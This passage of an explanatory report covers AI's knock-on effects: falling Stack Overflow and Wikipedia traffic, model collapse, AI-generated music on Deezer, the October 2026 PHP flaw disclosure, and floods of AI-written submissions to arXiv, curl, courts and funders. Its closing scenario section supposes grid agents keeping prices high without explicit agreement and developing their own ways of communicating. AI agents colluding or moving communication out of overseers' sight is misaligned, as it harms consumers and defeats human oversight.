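Programmers reacted to ChatGPT about as quickly as employers on Freelancer.com did. Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites this finding from a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

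That fall could start a loop. When AI answers a question, fewer people visit the page the answer drew on. The page then earns less or attracts fewer contributors, so less new material appears for people to read and for AI to learn from. Researchers have measured the drop in visits well and the loss of income or contributors to some extent, but the rest of the loop is mostly inference.

### Fewer visits

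The clearest measurement comes from Wikipedia. In May 2024, Google began showing users across the United States AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers placed above the search results. In a sample of about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, average monthly visits from search engines fell by about 16%, from 4,222 per article in the five months before the launch to 3,559 in the eight months after.

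*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles. Most readers of German Wikipedia live in Europe, where Google did not introduce AI Overviews by default until 2025. English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and German ones 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a loss of 5.45% that the German trend doesn't explain, or roughly 100 million visits a month. The same comparison with French gives 4.82%. Attributing the entire fall in English visits to AI Overviews would have made the estimated loss nearly three times as large.

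The method assumes that English and German readership would otherwise have changed in proportion. They did in the five months before May 2024, but that is a short record. The 5.45% figure understates the effect of seeing an AI Overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed Overviews for only some searches.

Studies of individual users find larger effects. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe Agarwal and Sen's two-week field experiment with 1,000 people, in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 Americans and found that people clicked on a source cited in an Overview in only about 1% of visits. They also clicked less overall when an Overview appeared, though this may partly reflect the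 kinds of question that trigger one.

News publishers lose clicks in the same way. AI platforms now send publishers more readers than they used to, but *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites estimates that these readers don't make up for those lost when searches end on Google's own page. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) lists an experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues that, according to its title, found that AI in search reduces referrals to publishers without improving the user's experience.

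AI summaries mostly haven't brought readers to publishers, because they often give people all they wanted to know. A forecaster could easily have predicted the opposite from the nearest precedent, Google News, which shows headlines and links from many newspapers. Publishers had feared that it would take their readers, but when it became unavailable in Spain, traffic to Spanish publishers fell. AI summaries also contain links, so they could have brought in readers too.

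The direction of the effect varies from site to site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which comments on Reddit increased after exposure to AI Overviews, possibly because the Overviews link to Reddit unusually often. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that adding AI answers to a news archive's own search led readers to cover more topics and to consume more of the same information as one another. According to the study, this result may depend on who runs the search, since a publisher keeps the readers who use its own tool.

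### Fewer contributors

The decline on Stack Overflow extended to the people who write its content. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) grouped users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT's release, then projected each group's trend forward and compared the projection with the group's activity the following year. Regular answerers, who made up about 2% of users, wrote fewer answers than projected. People who had mainly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more. Their answers grew more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

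This doesn't necessarily mean that the regulars lost interest. With fewer questions on the site, they had fewer chances to answer.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which kinds of questions disappeared. They used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python, posted from late 2020 to late 2025. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The number of advanced questions may still have fallen. It would have stayed the same if the total fell by 72%, and dropped if the total fell by more.

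Several checks suggest that AI caused much of the decline. Burtch and colleagues, whom *Beyond Code* (2025) cites, found that questions fell on Stack Overflow but not on Reddit, so people had not simply tired of online forums. Han and colleagues found no similar shift in topics when they repeated their analysis for 2019 to 2022. Across 30 programming languages, the change was also larger for those with more existing material on Stack Overflow, which gave AI models more to learn from. Pharmacologists would call this a dose–response relationship, but it is not conclusive, because the most popular languages may also have been the closest to running out of easy questions.

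Evidence from elsewhere is thinner. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues in which Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did. Lyu and colleagues found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less. For news publishers, the experiments measure clicks. Losing clicks could plausibly reduce income, and then the number of reporters, at any site that depends on advertising, but this is an inference.

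| Link in the loop | Stack Overflow | Wikipedia | News publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI answers reduce visits** | Measured | Measured | Measured, as clicks |
| **Contributions or income fall** | Measured | Weak evidence | Inferred |
| **Less new material appears** | Measured for easy questions | Inferred | Inferred |
| **Later answers get worse** | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |

### Whether the loop closes

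Kim and colleagues point out that a private conversation with an AI model adds nothing to public archives. A question on Stack Overflow might help thousands of later readers, while the same question put to ChatGPT helps only the person who asked. If the archive becomes outdated, even fewer people will visit it.

The eventual loss of visits depends on two numbers that researchers don't yet have. Suppose that a 1% fall in Wikipedia's visits reduces contributions by 0.5%, and that a 1% fall in contributions eventually reduces visits by 0.5%. Then *g*, the share of each loss of visits that returns as a further loss, is 0.25, and the initial 5.45% loss grows to about 7%. If both effects are 0.9% instead, *g* is 0.81 and the loss grows to about 29%.

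A second effect could counter the first and limit the damage. If a shortage of human material made AI's answers worse, people would have a reason to return to the sites that AI had drawn them away from, although the contributors might have left by then.

### Training AI on its own output

AI models may also learn from text that other AI models wrote. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a process they called model collapse. They trained a language model on human text, trained a second on the first one's output, and continued for several generations. Rare content disappeared and the output became less varied, and *Context Collapse* (2026) quotes the phrase "irreversible defects" to describe the result. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

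A small example shows why rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 100 is about an obscure disease, and each model learns from 100 documents generated by the previous one. There is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that none of the 100 mentions the disease. The next model then has no information about it, and neither do its successors.

That experiment mostly replaced the old data in each generation, whereas real developers can keep it. If the original 100 documents stay in the training set, the disease can't disappear. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that keeping human data and adding synthetic (AI-generated) data to it prevents much of the harm. In a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one's data replace the last. If the data accumulate, the contribution of generation *i* is diluted to 1/*i*²,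 and the total error never exceeds

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times its first-generation value.

By 2026 researchers agree that models collapse when they train only on synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this collapse inevitable and reports that accumulating real data can mitigate it. Researchers disagree more about training on a mix of real and synthetic data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also finds strong collapse when the two are mixed, but shows that training in two separate stages avoids it.

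Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In Shumailov's experiment the output degenerated, while under "strong collapse" a model only stops improving. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a model doing much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data, so a model could meet that definition and still be better than its predecessor.

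Developers also use synthetic data deliberately. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates candidate exercises aimed at a model's weaknesses, has a strong checker supply the answers, and adds the results to all the earlier data. But *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that such remedies assume the developer has control of the loop, knowledge of which model produced the text, or reliable labels. Someone who collects text from the open web may have none of these.

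Forecasts of an inevitable collapse were therefore right about the mechanism but left out the developers' response. The remaining danger comes from the first loop. An archive of old human text contains only what people knew when they wrote it, so it can't cover a programming tool released next year. The evidence from Stack Overflow is somewhat reassuring, because niche topics made up a growing share of questions and regular answerers increasingly asked about new topics. If the number of such questions is also holding up, people are still writing the material that AI most lacks.

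### Deezer: many uploads, few listeners

AI material can be produced in large volumes without reaching a large audience. In October 2026 the music-streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) on the company's website. Those tracks accounted for only 1–3% of listening. Even that figure overstates their audience, because up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically from software that plays a track repeatedly to collect royalties. If the same share applied in 2026, genuine listening to them would be as low as 0.15–0.45% of the total.

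The preprint server arXiv limited uploads of papers that month, but Deezer chose to act on tracks after they were uploaded. Its software analyses each track for signatures that music generators leave. It labels the tracks it identifies and keeps them out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. Deezer also withholds royalties on fraudulent streams. Uploads still kept rising, since a track costs almost nothing to make and other services may pay for it. In July, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer* that the company also planned to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months.

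The filter may not explain the whole gap between uploads and listening. Most new tracks by unknown musicians find few listeners on any service, so AI tracks might have done poorly without it. Listeners probably aren't recognizing AI music and avoiding it, because 97% of people in a survey for Deezer failed to tell it from human music in a blind test. Deezer also counts AI tracks that its software misses as human, which would make the 1–3% figure too low. And it sells the software to other companies, so it has an interest in the result.

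A better test would compare Deezer with a similar service that doesn't filter. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, provides the closest evidence. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their collections, whereas 74% of streaming users surveyed believed they had none. One track is a low threshold, and there is no comparable figure for long-standing Deezer users. Still, the finding suggests that AI music reaches many people on other services, mostly without their knowledge.

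In 2024, anyone who knew the cost of making a track could have predicted the surge in uploads. The influence of those uploads was much harder to predict because it depended on a rule that one company had not yet written.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Some cascades take only days. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. By the next day people in several countries had lost access to public websites, mostly because the owners had taken them offline as a precaution.

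*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had been known since an outside audit in 2024. Work on it stalled repeatedly because PHP's small security team could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and nobody knew of a way for attackers to exploit the flaw. Then researchers using AI showed that it could be exploited in practice, and a review by AI companies in August 2026 raised the alarm.

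Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, explains that the maintainers planned to publish the fixes on an agreed date, but word reportedly got out first. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, blames Chainguard, a software company that shipped its fixes early. The company's chief executive replied that reports of attacks justified the early release, which Barnes disputes.

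Website owners then had to patch their sites immediately or take them offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The Netherlands shut down its government portal and login system, and Finland shut down all its public-facing government services (林, 2026, *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響*). Japanese banks also went offline.

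The mass attack that many feared did not follow. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of attempts by 22 October, none successful according to German, Dutch and Japanese officials. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into one researcher's decoy servers, but there were still no reports of mass attacks. On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described six successful attacks counted by one security firm and another firm's claim that a suspected Chinese group had compromised 24 devices on about 23 and 24 October.

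Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The small number of break-ins is not enough to decide this, because the shutdowns and rapid patching may have kept it small. Decoy servers, which researchers leave unprotected on purpose, give a rough idea of what would have happened without those measures. Successful attacks on them show that unpatched sites were in real danger, but not how many would have been broken into.

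#### Which steps people could have foreseen

The first step was the easiest to foresee. In June, The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) described preparations to scan PHP projects with AI models. The 2024 audit had left a specific concern unresolved, and The PHP Foundation acknowledged in *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) that a limited budget had narrowed the audit's scope. As AI made such audits cheaper, someone was likely to revisit old concerns. A forecaster could have predicted this for widely used software in general without knowing that it would involve PHP or happen in October.

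A leak was also likely. If 200 organisations know a secret and each has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is only 13%. The shutdowns followed almost automatically, because an owner who can't patch a site within hours has few ways to protect it other than taking it offline. Their scale was harder to predict because it depended on how many governments would choose to close everything.

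The leak gave both attackers and defenders a reason to hurry. Which side would benefit more from the early news depended on how hard the flaws were to exploit, so any prediction had to be conditional, as it was for the honest applicants at the invented grant fund. Few people knew on 21 October how hard exploitation would be. According to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), dozens of experts had studied the attempted attacks two days later and considered mass exploitation unlikely. By then, governments had already taken their websites down.

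## Observed effects on institutions that receive submissions

PHP's security team was too small to deal quickly with every report it received. Courts, research funders and scientific archives have a similar problem because they accept documents from almost anyone but have a limited number of people to read them. The effort of writing used to keep the number of submissions manageable. AI agents remove most of that effort, while the number of readers stays about the same.

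Suppose people send a document whenever

*pv* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *v* is what success is worth and *c* is the cost of preparing the document. An objection to a tax bill might save €400 and have a 5% chance of succeeding, so it is worth €20 on average. If writing it takes €50 worth of time, nobody with such a weak case will bother. If an agent cuts the cost to €1, it becomes worth sending, though the case is no better than before. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that individuals rarely calculate like this, but that the model often describes whole populations well. Easier access increased demand even before AI agents existed. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, for example, reports rose by 33%.

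### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards. The archive received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The last of these batches also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

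Between 2016 and 2024, submissions to arXiv grew by just under 10% a year. At that rate, it would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, but it received nearly 16,000 more than that. Some of these probably report sound research that AI helped people finish sooner. But Gault (2026) reports that arXiv also complains of more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more studies that authors have split into several papers. Submissions to its AI research category grew more than sixfold in two years, while submissions overall roughly doubled. Growing interest in AI as a subject must explain part of that difference.

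Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers per calendar month across all subjects (闻乐, 2026). A rejected paper counts towards the limit, because a moderator has had to read it, but a paper that its author withdraws before publication does not. There is no exemption for conference deadlines. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out how many papers an author who uses AI can reasonably produce. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers, which could delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

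arXiv had already tried three narrower measures. In October 2025 it stopped accepting reviews and position papers in computer science unless they had passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

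#### Whether the cap worked

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that submissions to the server reached a record 42,152 in October. That was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays.

The cap may still have had an effect, because October can be busier than September. In 2024 arXiv received about 24,000 papers in October, roughly 17% more than the month before. The same increase in 2026 would have meant about 47,000 papers in October, so the cap may have held back around 5,000. This estimate is weak because it relies on one earlier year, and some authors may only have postponed their papers until November.

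A cap of this kind can't reduce total submissions by much unless a few people send a large share of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 34,000 of 40,000 monthly papers come from people who send one or two each, and the other 6,000 come from 1,000 people who send six each. A cap of two papers per person would cut the second group's submissions to 2,000 and the total to 36,000. If the first group's submissions then grew by 12%, the total would return to about 40,000. Moderators might still be better off, because the missing papers could have been the worst ones. Waiting times and rejection rates would therefore be better measures of success than the number of submissions.

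Authors can also adapt. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so five people who work together can still send ten papers a month. The day after the cap began, the blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would share out their submissions. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, adds that paper mills, which produce fraudulent papers for sale, could do the same. The monthly totals can't show whether this is happening, but arXiv could check its own records. If teams are sharing out submissions, the number of different submitters should have jumped in October, while prolific authors should have stayed on as many papers as before.

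Avasthi argues that the cap mainly hurts honest researchers, such as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Because rejected submissions count toward the cap, authors may also hold back unusual work that a moderator might turn down. These examples are plausible but don't show how many people the cap affects. A laboratory can ask a second member to submit the third paper, so the cap most restricts people who work alone.

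The endorsement rule may exclude more people than the cap does. A newcomer who knows no arXiv author may be unable to post at all, whereas the cap makes a prolific author wait a month. The rule is also an observed case of an institution relying on personal connections to screen submissions. Employers might similarly replace written applications with personal referrals, but that remains conjecture.

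### Paid bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and it runs on billions of devices. From 2019 its small team paid people who reported security flaws. According to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, more than 15% of the reports used to describe a real flaw, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. In the middle of that year, Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of reports were worthless text written by AI. Each report took up three or four people for half an hour or more. If three people spend half an hour on each, the team had to spend about 10 hours reading for every real flaw at the old rate and 30 hours at the new one.

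The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. This reduced *v* to the value of being credited with finding a flaw, so people had little reason to send a report they didn't believe in. By April, Stenberg said the project was receiving far fewer worthless reports, but so many others, often good ones, that they took up hours of each day.

Ending payments may not be why the reports to curl improved, because AI tools were also becoming much better at finding real flaws. The improvement also didn't free up the team's time. Removing bad submissions only partly helps when good ones also become easy to produce, because curl's developers can't ignore a genuine security flaw.

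### Courts and government offices

Schmitz and colleagues looked for similar surges in submissions to government services in 12 countries. They used AI to help search, checked the results themselves, and found 84 cases among 2,288 candidate services. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source that attributed the change to AI. Officials did so in 58 cases. The method can't show how much of any increase AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

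Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win.

Longer submissions are a separate problem from more submissions. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the 84 cases and more numerous in 60%. If a cap reduced the number of submissions to a court by a fifth but their average length doubled, the court would have 60% more to read.

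Governments responded in just over half of the cases, mostly with small steps. During a consultation on energy policy, Japanese officials blocked submissions from certain internet addresses and dismissed responses in batches. The Netherlands stopped intermediary firms from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues judge that such measures have worked where governments have tried them and that the strain on services has been moderate so far, but their data do not support quantitative claims. Courts have fewer options because the law generally obliges them to deal with every claim.

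### Research funders and journals

In July 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the medical research in the United States, announced a limit of six applications per lead researcher per year. The agency was concerned that AI tools let people send large numbers of applications, and said that one researcher had sent more than 40 in a single round.

The NIH limit is harder to get around than arXiv's because it counts every lead researcher named on an application. But it also gives researchers a reason to avoid joint applications, since each one counts toward the limit of everyone who leads it. The NIH expected the limit to affect few people, because few had been sending more than six applications a year. The limit therefore offers little protection against a general increase. If every researcher who used to apply once a year applied twice, the NIH would receive twice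 as many applications from them, and none of them would reach the limit.

Some journals have published large numbers of formulaic papers. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted studies that used NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health, to link a single factor to a disease. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared between January and early October 2024. The team suspects that AI tools and paper mills contributed. The count covers only published papers, so journals probably received many more. Some publishers have since tightened their checks on studies of public health data. If they apply stricter rules only to the best-known databases, authors can switch to others.

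### How people may respond to each rule

Every rule an institution adopts gives people a new reason to change what they do, so it can have second-order effects of its own.

| Response | What it reduces | What people may do next |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap per person** | Submissions from very prolific senders | Share them out among colleagues, or combine them into longer ones |
| **Fee** | Submissions with little chance of success | Give up a good case because they can't afford the fee |
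| **Identity check** | Fake and duplicate accounts | Pay real people to lend their names |
| **AI screening** | Hours spent on each submission | Rewrite submissions until the software accepts them |
| **End of payments** | Submissions made for money | Take serious work to someone who pays |

A fee comes closest to replacing the lost effort. In the tax example, a fee of €49 brings the cost back to €50, and the weak objection is no longer worth sending. But a fee is hardest on people with little money, while writing an objection was hardest for those with little time or education, so a fee would exclude different people.

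A fee that the office refunds to people who win would be better targeted. If the fee were €30, someone with a 5% chance of winning would lose an average of €28.50 for an expected gain of €20, while someone with a 60% chance would lose €12 for an expected gain of €240. A poor claimant would still need the €30 upfront, and Schmitz and colleagues note that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications.

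One recommendation is to build digital identity checks into the most exposed services before a flood of submissions begins. These checks let an office enforce a cap automatically, and can make applying easier if the office fills in information it already has. But they would not stop a verified claimant from sending a 4,000-page letter, and they could shut out people who have no digital identity.

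AI screening is the only one of these responses whose capacity can grow with the number of submissions. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases and obstacles such as fees or access limits in 14. Schmitz and colleagues still expect obstacles to become the default in a sudden surge, because governments can introduce them fastest. That prediction is compatible with the counts, since most of the AI tools handle only one step, such as sorting public comments, and most surges so far have been mild.

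*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that AI agents can reproduce the same systematic errors, whereas human reviewers bring partly independent expertise. Screening a submission a second time with the same model may therefore catch little that the first check missed. Institutions may end up with AI screening they didn't choose, because overworked reviewers use it on their own. 404 Media reports that journals' peer reviewers have been caught using ChatGPT, partly because of the demands on their time.

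Avasthi proposes that software check whether a paper comes with its data, code and a record of how the work was done. Honest researchers already have most of this, and faking it convincingly is much harder, so the check would raise *c* mainly for people with no real research to report. It would work less well for theoretical papers, which may have no data to attach, and agents may get better at faking these records.

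#### Coordination with developers

These rules all leave the work to the institution. Großmann (2026) proposes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that developers and institutions coordinate directly when agents begin to overwhelm public submission systems. The reasoning is much like SIPRI's argument that AI systems can cause harm together even when each behaves as intended.

Großmann doesn't specify what the coordination would involve. A developer could, for example, warn arXiv before releasing a feature that submits papers automatically, or program its agents to respect an institution's limits. Either measure would do little about the floods of submissions Schmitz and colleagues describe, because nearly all of them came from people who generated text with AI and then submitted it by hand. The developer's logs would contain the generated text but might not show whether anyone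 sent it. Users could also switch to a model that runs on their own computer. Developers also have little commercial reason to restrict a service their customers pay for.

### What people foresaw

In October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Harvard student Max Weiss used the language model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments and submitted them automatically to a US government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received. In a test, people did no better than guessing at telling them apart from human comments. Weiss then told the government which comments were fake so that it could disregard them. He was right that language models could flood institutions with submissions, but his warning concerned deliberate deception, whereas Schmitz and colleagues find that most of the people behind recent floods are acting in good faith.

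Many later warnings described surges in submissions that had already begun. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to new submissions after receiving about 500 AI-written stories in less than three weeks, alongside 700 others. Singh (2025) described the threat to arXiv on 30 October 2025, eleven months before the cap, but arXiv tightened its computer science rules the next day, so the problem was already under way. According to The Decoder, arXiv said at the time that it might extend such measures to other fields if they received similar waves of papers. Within a year it acted in every field, but with a cap instead of a rule about types of paper.

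The timing was harder to foresee than the overload. Clarkesworld was flooded with submissions within three months of ChatGPT's release, but the share of curl's bug reports that described real flaws collapsed only in 2025, and arXiv's submissions doubled only after September 2024. The order makes some sense in hindsight, because bug reports and scientific papers have to look technically plausible, and early chatbots often could not write ones that did.

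Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the most exposed services are those where success brings large rewards and where complicated paperwork used to keep demand down. A forecaster could have used that rule in 2022 to identify courts and bug bounties. Someone who looked only at direct payments would have missed arXiv, which pays its authors nothing but can help their careers.

The institutions' responses were even harder to predict. Clarkesworld closed temporarily, curl stopped paying, the NIH and arXiv set limits, and Japanese officials blocked internet addresses. A forecaster could have listed all of these options in advance and worked out what each might lead to, but predicting which one an institution would choose also required knowing what its rules allowed and how quickly it could act. For example, curl could end its payments with an announcement, but a German court can't simply stop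 accepting claims.

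## Forecasts, scenario exercises and simulated societies

Forecasters can also try to predict how people and institutions will respond to AI agents by surveying experts, running structured group exercises, or having AI systems play the people concerned. These alternatives are mostly easier to apply than a signed network, so the case for borrowing from ecology and pharmacology depends partly on how well the alternatives have worked.

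### Social scientists against simple rules

In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists predicted how 12 measures of American life, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, would change month by month over the following year. The Forecasting Collaborative, a group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, ran this tournament and a second one that November, in which 120 teams forecast the remaining six months (*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, 2023). Every team received the same past data. The organisers also asked 802 members of the public to forecast from the same data, and calculated what three simple rules would have predicted: the historical average, a straight line extended through past values, and a random walk, in which each month's value is the previous one plus a random step.

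They scored the forecasts as

average error of the forecasts / average month-to-month change in the past data

If a measure usually moves by 2 points a month and a team's forecasts are off by 6 points on average, the team scores 3. Lower scores are better. In the first round, the teams' average scores ranged from about 1 to about 6, depending on the measure.

The social scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures in the first round and five in the second. They were more accurate than the public on four measures. Even against the five best forecasts for each measure, a simple linear regression had the smaller error about half the time. Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied only on theory or intuition, and simple statistical models did better than complex ones. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

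The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to forecast because many measures jumped and then drifted back, but forecasters of AI's effects also have to predict what happens during a large disturbance. Teams that entered both rounds improved their average score for the same six months from 2.54 to 1.99 after seeing data from the start of the pandemic. Newcomers in the second round did just as well, so the improvement probably came from the data rather than from practice.

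The tournament scored teams on how well they forecast overall levels, such as the level of polarisation. A team could forecast that level correctly and still be wrong about how the pandemic had affected it.

### The claim that 47% of jobs were at risk

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford published the best-known forecast about automation. With machine-learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on nine measures of what an occupation requires, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American employment.

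News reports often turned this estimate into a prediction that 47% of jobs would disappear within 20 years. Frey and Osborne had written that the jobs could be automated, and that they were not trying to estimate how many actually would be. They caused some of the confusion by adding that it might happen within a decade or two.

US payrolls grew by about 20 million people between 2013 and 2023. That growth counts against the forecast in the news reports, but hardly against the original, which included no firm date or number of jobs lost. The 47% estimate also depended heavily on treating each occupation as a unit. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and colleagues looked instead at the tasks individual workers reported doing and estimated that 9% of jobs were highly automatable.

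The ratings of particular occupations are easier to judge. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable, writers 3.8% and developers of software applications 4.2%. They expected creative work to remain difficult for computers, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so that reasoning has not held up. The low rating for developers as a whole occupation may still prove right, since the company still employs them.

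Even a perfect version of this forecast would have covered only first-order effects, because the model did not include employers who could cut junior posts, retrain people, or lower prices and win more customers.

### What recent expert panels forecast

Most questions for recent panels are also about what AI will be able to do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a person. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey closed.

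The panel did answer some questions about society, but its answers will be hard to score. For example, 68% of the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Nobody can check this until the 2040s, and then only if researchers agree on how to measure people's ability to form such relationships and on what that ability would have been without AI.

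Economic consequences have received more attention. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and several universities collected forecasts from 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey closed in February 2026, so there has been little time to compare its forecasts with events.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. People forecasting AI's effects therefore can't assume that subject expertise makes up for a lack of forecasting skill.

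### The futures wheel

A futures wheel is a brainstorming exercise for finding indirect effects. Participants write a new development in the middle of a page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They write the answers around it, then ask the same question about each answer. Three rounds are usually enough. If every entry leads to three more, the third round produces 27 consequences.

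*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) used AI to brainstorm the consequences of four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted dying. Six copies of a language model worked separately, each with a different attitude, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", because without these attitudes over 90% of the third-round consequences were harmful. Runs produced an average of 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, and further AI steps reduced these to between 27 and 47 distinct risks.

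In total, 170 specialists rated 93% of the AI-generated risks as systemic, meaning that they could affect society widely. Seven more senior experts put the share at about 75%. Risks that people had thought of without AI were usually much less systemic, but raters considered them more likely and more severe. The comparison favours the AI somewhat, because its instructions for the third round included a definition of a systemic consequence.

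The senior experts also added 19 risks that the AI had missed. One was that a child might tell the toy about being abused and no adult would hear of it. They set aside some of the AI's suggestions because these were too vague or described risks that any AI product could pose.

Fröhling and colleagues do not report checking the predicted effects against actual events. Companion chatbots have been widely used for years, so researchers could look for some of these effects now, but many entries are too vague to check. For example, "Societal inequalities deepen significantly" does not include a date, a place or the size of the change.

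The likelihood ratings are also suspect. For every product, specialists on average rated the risks as more likely than not, but the cards they rated showed only the final risk and its impact, not the steps that led there. If each of three steps has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only a 22% chance of happening. The last step could still happen in other ways, but then the product would not be the cause.

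The branches of a futures wheel also never rejoin. For the invented grant fund, the wheel would put the harm from crowding and the help from screening on separate branches, whereas a signed network shows that both affect the same applicants.

#### Scenarios for power grids and welfare offices

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use detailed scenarios to look for harms that arise when AI agents interact. For an electricity grid run with the help of agents, they describe four patterns: trading agents that follow one another and make prices volatile, agents that keep prices high without explicit agreement, chaotic markets caused by mixing different kinds of agent, and agents that develop their own ways of communicating. For welfare services, they describe "implicit social scoring", in which agents come to rank people although nobody set up a scoring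 scheme.

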